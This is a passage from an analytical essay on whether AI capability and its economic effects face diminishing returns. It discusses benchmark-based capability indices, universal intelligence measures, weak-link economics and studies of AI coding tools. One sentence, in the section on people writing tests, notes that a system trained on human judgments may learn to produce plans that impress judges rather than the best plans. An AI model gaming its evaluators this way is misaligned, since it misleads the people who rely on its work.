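| Difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 30 | 9% | 27% | 45% |
| 90% of tasks from −3 to 3, 10% from 3 to 30 | 45% | 90% | 93% |
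| The same mixture, with each task in the harder group counting ten times | 24% | 53% | 65% |

When difficulties stop at 3, moving from 0 to 6 adds 49 percentage points and moving from 6 to 12 adds less than one. The sceptic would be right if all tasks were like this. When difficulties continue to 30, each move adds about 18 points, so the average shows almost no diminishing returns over this stretch. Success on each task still levels off near 100%, but the average keeps rising because the system begins to succeed at harder tasks as it masters easier ones.

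The mixture in the last two rows is probably more realistic than either even spread, since people tend to spend their days on tasks they can do. If all tasks count equally, the system at 12 is only 3 points ahead of the one at 6, but the gap widens to 12 points if each task in the harder group is worth ten times as much. The sceptic and the respondent could therefore agree about the limit on every task and still disagree about the total, because they assume different spreads of difficulty or value the hard tasks differently.

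The model leaves out chance. No amount of ability would raise the success rate at calling coin tosses above half, so a set with many such tasks would have a lower maximum. The model also uses a single number for ability, although real systems are much better at some things than others.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can measure

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, uses a model of this family for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. For a model *m* and a benchmark *b*, they assume that

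score = σ(α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α depends on how much the questions within a benchmark vary in difficulty. The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them.

The method can compare two models that never took the same test, if other models link their tests. Exam designers use a similar technique, item response theory, to place students and questions on one scale. They normally work from each student's answers to individual questions, whereas Ho and colleagues used only each model's average score on each benchmark, because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question.

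Most benchmarks in the data became too easy within months or years of their release, and scores on them levelled off. But the leading models' capability, as estimated from all the benchmarks together, kept rising in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This is good evidence for the respondent's narrower point.

The steady rise is partly a result of how the scale is defined. Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero point and a unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI converts the results to larger numbers for its public index, where GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Because the zero point was a choice, these scores don't mean that Astra is 11% more capable, just as a day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C.

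The study also shows how the resources needed to close a gap in ability can shrink over time. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Under the study's central estimate of the returns to computing power, a developer who kept the same methods would need about 500 times as much training compute to close that gap. But better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, so after two years a developer could reach GPT-5's level with about 14 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

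Both figures are very rough. The estimate of returns to computing power comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the figure of 500 could be from 190 to 6,300 depending on the family. Estimates of the annual saving from better methods range from nothing to fiftyfold.

The index can barely measure capability above the level of the hardest benchmark. When a system gets nearly every question right, a wide range of capabilities fits its scores about equally well, as with the systems at 6 and 12. Faulty answer keys make this worse. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, two perfect systems and a slightly imperfect one will all score about 98%.

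The same problem affects difficulty estimates for a benchmark that every model fails. A model at ability 0 will probably get none of 100 questions right whether their difficulty is 6 or 12. Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates for the hardest benchmarks are uncertain and probably too high, because few models had done well on them. They placed FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the most difficult. Within a year, it had become too easy to separate the best systems. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch AI had declared the test saturated.

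Epoch AI can extend the scale upwards by adding harder benchmarks, as it has done before. But the index can't measure how many useful tasks lie beyond the ones already tested. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful work and probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Adding up every possible task

One way to avoid choosing a list of tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a whole simulated world, as long as a computer program can describe how it responds to the agent's actions. Their formula is

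Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ. *V*(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward there, which the definition caps at 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and earns a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, and no amount of intelligence can improve on it. With biased coins, a good agent will notice the bias and change its guess. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very highly in one environment and badly in almost all others, so its universal intelligence would be very low.

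Because every score has a limit and the weights add up to no more than 1, the total also has a limit. Only AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, reaches the maximum. It considers every computable environment, weighs each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what the agent has seen, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The upper bound on intelligence does not prove the sceptic's conclusion, because whether there is a bound depends on the scale used, as Hutter (2012) explains in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. He imagines a world in which the only activity is chess and a program's intelligence, *I*, grows steadily from 0 to the maximum of 1. If we instead measure intelligence by 1/(1 − *I*), scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the measure goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play.

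The program's moves are the same on both scales, so we can't tell from either scale alone whether the last improvements matter. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible for chess, and that no real explosion of intelligence would occur in a chess-like world. He adds that the real world is vastly richer than chess.

Hutter leaves open where humans stand on the scale of universal intelligence. They might be so far below the maximum that the rise of AI would look like an explosion to them, even though it would eventually have to stop. Or they might already be nearly optimal at achieving their goals. He doubts this but can't rule it out, because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series should end near us. That is a reasonable starting point, but comparing three kinds of animal isn't enough to tell how far the series continues.

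An agent could score near the maximum and still fail in almost all environments. Suppose there were exactly one environment of each length, from one bit upwards, with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. An agent that was perfect in the first ten and useless in all the others would score 0.999. A perfect agent would score 1, only 0.001 more, despite also succeeding in infinitely many harder environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes this objection to the actual measure. Almost all environments need programs of more than 100 bits, yet performance in the simpler ones determines almost the whole score.

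Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure.

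The weights also depend on the programming language. If an environment's description is 20 bits longer in one language than in another, its weight is about a million times smaller in the first. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", because the choice of language can change the results drastically.

So nobody can use the formula to show that people are near the top. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the formula isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly, and Legg and Hutter write that, without experiments, it is hard to know how well humans would perform. They suspect that people might do worse than expected, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

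Hutter also separates intelligence from speed. Two agents at the limit of intelligence can still differ in how fast they act and how much information they have. If humans were close to the limit, he suggests, they could understand a slow-motion recording of fast machines but couldn't keep up with them in real time. In Redwood Research's scenario, the millionfold increase in effective compute also allows roughly a thousand times as many copies of the system, each running about four times as fast. A limit on intelligence would therefore do little to limit the total amount of thinking.

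### Whether the harder tasks matter

The respondent's side can always find harder tasks. Players can add another row to a Hex board, and each added row multiplies the compute needed to learn perfect play by about seven. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask others to factor the product. Tasks of this kind have no maximum difficulty, so the spread in the test model could extend as far as we like.

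Even if some tasks are beyond human ability, succeeding at them may not change anything. Hardly anybody cares, for example, who would win at Hex on a board with a thousand rows. If all the tasks beyond human ability were like this, a system could be immensely more capable than people and still achieve little that matters. The sceptic could therefore accept the whole reply and say that no important task has a difficulty above about 3.

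But a task that nobody can do may still be valuable, and its difficulty can be the reason. Finding the prime factors of large numbers had little practical use until 1977, when Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman based a method of encryption on its difficulty. Because people came to depend on that encryption, someone who could now factor numbers hundreds of digits long could read a great deal of private communication.

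Second Thoughts gives a more general reason to expect large rewards for ability. A worker on a complex project has to divide it into parts and carry out each one. A weaker programmer who plans twice as many steps and takes twice as long over each will take four times as long overall. A twofold disadvantage at each of five levels of planning would make the project take 32 times as long. Small differences in skill could then produce large differences in results, provided that nothing outside the worker's control sets the pace, as an assembly line does.

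The same essay also raises the possibility, which favours the sceptic, that the advantage of machines shrinks as tasks become more open-ended. Computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplication and by a smaller one at chess, and when the essay appeared they could not yet write a good novel. The reason may be that the number of possibilities grows too fast for any mind to handle, and humans are already close to the most that can be done. The essay leaves the question open.

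The pattern is weak evidence. Engineers automated multiplication first because it suits machines well, so the order in which tasks were automated reflects the history of computing as well as the limits of the tasks. And while machines still trail people at writing novels, we can't learn from their results how far they will eventually surpass us. The essay's claim that a computer could not beat the human champion when starting without a queen looks doubtful after Leela's results in one-minute games, though it may still be true of slow games.

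Redwood Research expects the value of extra ability to differ between fields. In some, being six standard deviations better than the best human may hardly help. In AI research, the best people seem to achieve much more than ordinary professionals, which suggests that returns don't stop right at the top of the human range, though they could stop soon above it. Redwood adds that an AI system will often have several ways to reach a goal, so a limit on one task may not hold it back. For instance, a farmer who can't predict next month's frost can heat a greenhouse.

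### When people write the tests

The sceptic also expected AI to stop at a "low superintelligence" because people would write the tests that developers used to train it.

The model supports this for a fixed test. If difficulties run from −3 to 3, an extra unit of ability raises the average score by 15 percentage points for a system at 0, about 0.5 points for one at 6, and about 0.001 points for one at 12. A developer who selected new versions by this score alone would soon be unable to tell whether they were improving. The system would already be well above human level, because the sceptic wanted tests on which even the top 1% of people would fall short of full marks, but selecting by the score would do little to improve it further.

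The respondent pointed out that developers, or an AI system able to do their job, can replace the test with a harder one. People already do this. In Ho and colleagues' data, the estimated difficulty of new benchmarks has risen over time. The sceptic had even proposed automating part of the process. When a factory robot met an unexpected obstacle, software could add the obstacle to a simulator, and later versions would have to deal with it.

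The sceptic still worried that the people who designed the simulator and its scoring would be no cleverer than before. For many tasks that isn't a problem, because checking an answer takes much less ability than finding it. A schoolchild with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes, ask for the factors of the product and check any answer instantly, without knowing how to factor it. A computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. In a game, the system can play against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. AlphaGo Zero passed every human player this way, although its programmers could not have written down the moves it should make.

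The worry is more serious for tasks with no easy and reliable check. The sceptic doubted that mastering games could teach a system to organise an invasion or build a particle accelerator the size of the solar system. We can score a plan for such a project only by carrying it out, trusting a simulation or asking people to judge it. If people judge the plans, the system may learn to produce plans that impress them, which may not be the best ones.

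New tests can therefore take training far beyond human level wherever people can check the results. To get the same effect elsewhere, skills learned on checkable tasks must carry over, or the system must learn from what happens in the world. The sceptic and the respondent disagreed about how well skills would carry over, and neither had measurements. The speed of experiments again limits learning from the world.

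### A high ceiling and a slow climb

Even if the sceptic is wrong about all of this and valuable tasks continue up to a difficulty of 30, the mildly superhuman range could still take a long time to cross. If each additional unit of ability required ten times the resources of the last, a lead of 6 would require a million times the resources of human level, and a lead of 30 would require 10³⁰ times as much. A high ceiling leaves room for improvement, but the time needed depends on the resources each step requires and how quickly resources and methods improve.

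A low ceiling can even lengthen the time AI spends in the mildly superhuman range. If no agent could ever get more than 3 units above the best humans, AI might reach that level within a year of passing them and then stay there permanently. The sceptic sometimes seemed to mean this outcome and sometimes a long, expensive climb, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

The respondent's argument has a gap here too. Programs had crossed the human range quickly in Go, and the respondent asked why the range should be wide across many tasks if it was narrow on most of them. One answer is that a system may cross the range at different times on different tasks. Suppose a system reached human level on 20 tasks, one each year, and took a year on each to go from slightly better than the best humans to overwhelmingly better. It would take 20 years from the start of the first crossing to the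 end of the last.

Differences in task difficulty have a similar effect in the test model. A system needs to gain 4.4 units of ability to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of success on any one task. It needs to gain about 26 units to raise its average chance of success from 10% to 90% across tasks with difficulties from −3 to 30.

Real systems have uneven abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. A single number for overall capability still predicted most scores fairly well, so the unevenness has limits, at least among the skills that benchmarks measure. It may be greater when other skills are included. For example, a system could be far ahead of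 every human at mathematics while still learning to run a laboratory.

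## When a limited task holds back the whole

An AI system that is very good at mathematics but poor at laboratory work might design a battery in an afternoon, but it could still take months for someone to build and test it. Most useful results depend on many tasks. So even if AI ability has no limit near human level, there may be such a limit on what AI can achieve, because a single slow or unreliable step, called a weak link, can hold back everything that depends on it.

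This is a better argument for modest effects than the one about task optima. It requires only that AI can't improve a few tasks that are essential to the result, so it could hold even if humans are far from the optimum on every task.

### Average, weakest and best

Suppose a project has ten tasks, each with a score of 1, and AI raises one of the scores to 100. The effect on the project depends on how the scores combine:

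- If the result is the average score, it rises from 1 to 10.9.
- If the result is the weakest score, it stays at 1.
- If the result is the best score, it rises to 100.

If AI raises nine of the ten scores to 100, the average is 90.1, but the weakest score is still 1.

A call centre's overall performance is close to an average across its conversations. Each conversation is separate, so an AI system that handles half of them well improves overall performance even if it can't handle the rest. The test model with easy and hard tasks also used an average.

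The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the standard example of the weakest task deciding the result. The shuttle launched in very cold weather in 1986, which made the rubber seals in its booster rockets, called O-rings, brittle. The seals leaked and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven crew members. Better engines or computers would not have prevented this. The economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after the O-ring.

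In mathematics, the result often depends on the best attempt. Someone who tries twenty ways to prove a theorem needs only one to work.

Many projects combine tasks in more than one way. A drug company can test thousands of molecules to find a good one, so at that stage the best attempt matters. The chosen molecule must then be safe, effective and possible to manufacture, and failing at any of these ends the project. If the company sells several drugs, its income is the sum of what each one earns.

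### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to any job whose steps follow one another. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *A* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up of the whole = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*A*)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80% of the work 10 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so no speed-up of that part can make the whole more than 5 times faster.

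| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI's part 10 times faster | AI's part 100 times faster | AI's part instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Each row shows diminishing returns. When AI does 80% of the work, making it ten times faster again raises the overall speed by only about a third. The last column shows increasing returns, since going from 50% of the work to 80% multiplies the maximum speed-up by 2.5, and going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by 5. Improving AI at the work it already does will therefore soon make little further difference, but the gains keep growing as it takes over new kinds of work.

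### Weak links in an economy

Economists have a more general version, in which plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, introduce it with this formula for total output *Y*:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is less than 1, the tasks are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the others.

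If σ is ½ and there are two tasks, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). With 10 units of each task, total output is 5. Doubling the first task raises the total to 6.7, and an infinite amount raises it to 10. When σ is below 1, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task.

As σ approaches 0, the weakest task alone determines the total. As σ becomes very large, the formula approaches a simple sum, which behaves like an average. No positive value of σ makes the best task alone determine the total, so an economist who applies this formula across tasks rules out that possibility before looking at any data.

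Suppose AI provides an unlimited amount of some tasks, which together account for a share *s* of spending, while the inputs to all other tasks stay the same. Output is then multiplied by

1/(1 − *s*)^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is ½, this equals 1/(1 − *s*), the same as the maximum speedup in Amdahl's law. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post about recent work by Charles Jones. Infinite free software would therefore multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%.

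The blog post also reports Jones's calculation that output would rise by only 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2, but if σ is ½, it predicts that output would double. The prediction therefore depends heavily on a number that is difficult to measure.

The gain in output also depends on what the replaced workers do next. In an economy where labour is the only input, σ is 0.2, and AI takes over half the tasks, output rises by 19% if the workers who did those tasks stay at home. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, output rises by about 140%. An accountant needs time to become a good plumber, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and grow as people retrained.

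History offers some support for weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Computers can do a calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

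Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth from then until 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. This fits the last column of the Amdahl table, where the large gains come from extending automation to more of the work. But the estimate depends on a list of automated tasks that they compiled with ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

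They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must become inaccurate before then. In both cases weak links slow the acceleration, and growth explodes only when machines take over the last of them.

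The paper is a preliminary draft whose numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a rise in output of just 4% by 2040 from the same work, and argues that views about weak links explain much of the disagreement between the two groups. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, accepts that weak links matter but thinks automation will come sooner, and so expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

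### Writing more code than anyone releases

Software is a good place to test the argument because programmers leave records at each stage of their work. They write lines of code in files, save related changes as a "commit", and submit finished changes for colleagues to review in a "pull request". Eventually they package the project as a release that other people can use.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who hadn't, using the second developer's activity from exactly one year earlier. The earlier date reduced the problem that many apparent non-adopters may have been using AI privately. The table shows the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

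| Output | AI that completes lines of code | Agents that a developer supervises | All tools, including autonomous agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The increase shrinks at almost every stage, as it would if people still had to check the code, fit it together and decide when it was ready. Demirer and colleagues used the first column to estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. They call this estimate suggestive because they fitted two parameters to five results and assumed that both were the same at every stage.

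Demirer and colleagues estimate that even unlimited code could increase the number of files changed by no more than 59%, but supervised agents increased it by 187%. They attribute the difference to agents' help with later stages, whereas the older tools only helped people write lines of code. If so, the weak link is moving towards the end of the process as the tools improve.

The figures of 180% and 30% in the last column add up separate estimates, so they don't measure the change in one group of developers who used each type of tool in turn. The results for code completion come from people who adopted it in 2022, while those for agents come from 2025. The estimate for releases also uses a much smaller sample, because most developers had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted the tool. Among supervised agents, Claude Code raised releases by 29%, but the estimates for the other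 two products were close to zero.

Some of the increase in commits may also have come from developers adopting tools just before busy periods. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, made 23% more commits afterward, which is too small an increase to explain the effect of the agents. It is harder to know how much of the drop between stages is real. AI systems tend to write long-winded code, which inflates the number of lines, and a count of releases doesn't capture any improvement in what each release contains.

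Demirer and colleagues also looked for effects on software users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may have had no more time to look for apps than before. In the second case, the weak link is customers' attention, which better programming can't increase.

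### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so it was an unusually favourable place to attempt this.

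It reached the target in about ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure.

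Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two alternative methods gave average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. A pull request also has to go through several more stages before it becomes part of a product that customers use, so the results don't conflict with the small increase in releases on GitHub.

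The number of pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company handled this mostly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%.

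If human review had been a strict weak link, the company could not have doubled its output while cutting back on review. Either much of the review was unnecessary, or AI did it well enough, or the cutback was creating problems that would appear later. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on defects that customers found or how hard the code would be to maintain, so they couldn't rule out a slower decline.

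### Ways around a slow step

One reply to the argument from weak links is that people can reorganise work to avoid a slow step, as the company did. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this within a task. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model, a firm uses the cheapest method for each task, so one good new method is enough to remove a weak link. The model is less suited to changes that make a task unnecessary, because it keeps the set of tasks fixed.

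People can also speed up the slow step, and the reward for doing so grows as everything else gets faster. In the 100-hour project, the part that AI couldn't help with took 20% of the time at first, but 71% after AI had sped up the rest. Halving that part would then cut the total from 28 hours to 18, while making AI's part instant would cut it only to 20. A sensible manager would therefore move money and talented people to the slow step, and AI developers have the same incentive to work on it.

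A different reply applies where only the best attempt counts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An approach to a proof that works only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 99.3% chance in 500. An AI system that developers can run thousands of times could therefore achieve a great deal even if most attempts fail. This is roughly how AlphaEvolve found new mathematical constructions, although its attempts weren't independent because it built on the best earlier ones.

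The formula works only if someone can recognise a success with little effort. Otherwise checking limits progress, as it did for much of the mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026. The new attempts must also be about as good as the old ones, or adding more can fail to produce more successes. For example, a few hits attract most users of iPhone apps, but doubling the number of apps didn't noticeably produce more hits, at least within three months of launch.

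Computer security combines tasks in both ways at once. Suppose a bank has 100 separate defences, each with a 3% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can find. The bank is safe only if every defence holds, which has a probability of about 5%, while the attacker needs only one flaw and so has about a 95% chance of getting in. Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but bring some of its dangers sooner, since damaging one link can do great harm.

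### Temporary and permanent weak links

Many weak links last only until someone automates them or finds a way around them. Code review at the company in He and colleagues' study may have been one of these. Others may be permanent. AI can't create more land, for example, and some customers will always want a human priest or footballer. A law requiring a person to sign off on a decision lies in between, because a government can repeal it but may not want to. Some experiments also take a fixed time, such as a trial that follows patients for a year.

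A permanent weak link sets a limit, but the limit may be very high. If AI could do 99% of a project instantly but never help with the rest, the project would become 100 times faster. If output of the scarcest task in an economy keeps growing by 1% a year, total output can keep growing too, though in the long run not much faster than that. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single permanent weak link would prevent explosive growth, but people could still become far richer than today.

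A temporary weak link delays the effects of greater capability but does not permanently limit them. While it lasts, it can be hard to tell from a permanent one. Anyone who measured only the speed of the 100-hour project would see it level off just below 5 times the original speed, whether the remaining 20 hours of work were impossible to automate or just not automated yet. To tell the difference, they would have to find out why that work was still slow.

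The delay can also make the eventual change more abrupt. If AI does 80% of the work 10 times faster and then learns to do the rest equally fast, the project goes from 3.6 to 10 times its original speed, a 2.8-fold jump. If AI has become 100 times faster at its part by the time it learns to do the rest equally fast, the project goes from 4.8 to 100 times its original speed, about a 21-fold jump.

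## Extrapolating from human differences and past progress

Nobody can yet observe a vastly superhuman system on most tasks, so people estimate what its extra ability would achieve by projecting from things they can observe, such as the careers of very clever people or past progress in AI. All of these projections go beyond the range of the data.

### Clever people in powerful jobs

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept that AI may come to process information far better than people. They expect this to help an engineer much more than a chief executive, because an engineer can test a bridge design before building it, while a ten-year strategy depends on events nobody can predict. As evidence, they argue that if fast information processing were the key to running a company or a country, leaders would score in the top 0.1% on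 cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average.

The Swedish army used to test nearly every young man, so researchers could look up the scores of men who later rose to the top. Barak and Edelman reproduce these averages from work by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues:

| Occupation | Average score, out of 9 | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings, thousands of kronor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
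| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

About the top 4% of men receive the highest score, 9. If every man in a profession were three standard deviations above average, the profession would score 9, which this scale converts to only +2 standard deviations, so Barak and Edelman could not have found what they were looking for with this test. But 6.7 is far below 9, and they are right that big companies don't choose their leaders mainly by cognitive ability.

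The table fits small but constant returns to ability just as well as diminishing ones, so it doesn't show that extra ability is of little use to a leader. Suppose that boards choose the top one in a thousand candidates by overall suitability, that test scores have only a 0.25 correlation with suitability, and that each extra point on the test helps as much as the last. On a normal distribution, the top one in a thousand average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in suitability, so their test scores would average 0.25 × 3.37, or 0.84, standard deviations above the mean. That is almost exactly the figure for chief executives of large companies.

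The comparison with doctors is also misleading, because Swedish medical schools select students largely by grades and an aptitude test, regardless of what the job requires. Among chief executives, average scores rise with company size, even though Barak and Edelman argue that ability matters less as decisions involve more people and longer periods.

In reply to the suggestion that companies could be making a mistake, they argue that chief executives are so expensive that boards would surely have hired cleverer ones if it paid. That seems plausible, but a board has to choose among real candidates, and very few people combine exceptional ability, experience, contacts and charm. A developer improving an AI system doesn't necessarily have to give up one quality to get another.

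### Ability and income

Income allows a much larger test than the careers of chief executives. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive ability test with their wages. Average scores rose with wages over most of the range, but levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean for men earning more than €60,000 a year. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

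Prestige followed a similar but weaker pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive abilities. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck and social background probably matter a great deal at the top, and notes that the study covered only men in one country.

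The blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) objects that the top 1% is only about 590 men, who may not yet have reached their peak earnings. Even with so few men, the average has a standard error of at most about 0.04 standard deviations, so chance could explain the slight dip at the very top but not the plateau.

A more basic difficulty is that the plateau describes the average ability of people with a given income, whereas an argument about returns depends on the average income of people with a given ability. For example, if 300 of 1,000 high-ability people and 100 of 1,000 ordinary-ability people get well-paid jobs, and one in ten of the well-paid then become rich by pure luck, there will be 30 rich people of high ability and 10 of ordinary ability. High-ability people make up 75% of both the well-paid and the rich, so average ability is the same in both groups, even though a person of high ability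 is three times as likely to become rich as a person of ordinary ability.

Finland has similar army records, and they show no plateau. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used up to 336,000 men with test scores and complete earnings records from ages 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves are very similar for the lower 90% of earners, but the Finnish curve gets steeper near the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile of test scores. Those at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged the 68th percentile of test scores, and those in the top percentile averaged the 80th. When Terviö instead looked at how earnings varied with ability, earnings rose at every level of ability, again most steeply near the top.

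Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reports on a later paper by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö, which found the same pattern among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Top earners varied less in ability than other people. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores were top earners.

Nobody has fully explained why Sweden is different. Terviö wondered whether rich Swedes take more of their income as capital gains, which wage records omit, or whether some future high earners made little effort on the Swedish test. The blog post *IQ & Income* suggests that career stage explains the difference, because the plateau is clearest in the tenth year of work and ability still rises with income in the twentieth. But according to Terviö, the main Swedish and Finnish results both use earnings at ages 35 to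 45, so career stage can explain less of the difference.

The best income data give no general support for diminishing returns among people, and in two countries out of three they suggest increasing returns. But they don't show that output grows as steeply as pay, because where people compete for the same few positions, a slightly better candidate can earn far more without producing far more.

### Three standard deviations and beyond

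Sceptics of rapid AI progress often make a stronger claim, that gains shrink far above the average. They say that people six standard deviations above the mean don't seem as far ahead of people three above it as those people are ahead of the median.

On a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is above +3 standard deviations, and about one in a billion, or eight people worldwide, is above +6. No test could identify those eight, because test designers set scores by comparing people with a sample, usually of a few thousand, and fitting the results to a bell curve. Anyone trying to name them will probably think of famous scientists, whom we know about because of their achievements. A standard deviation measures how rare a score is, so we can't assume that the step from +3 to +6 adds as much ability as the step from 0 to +3.

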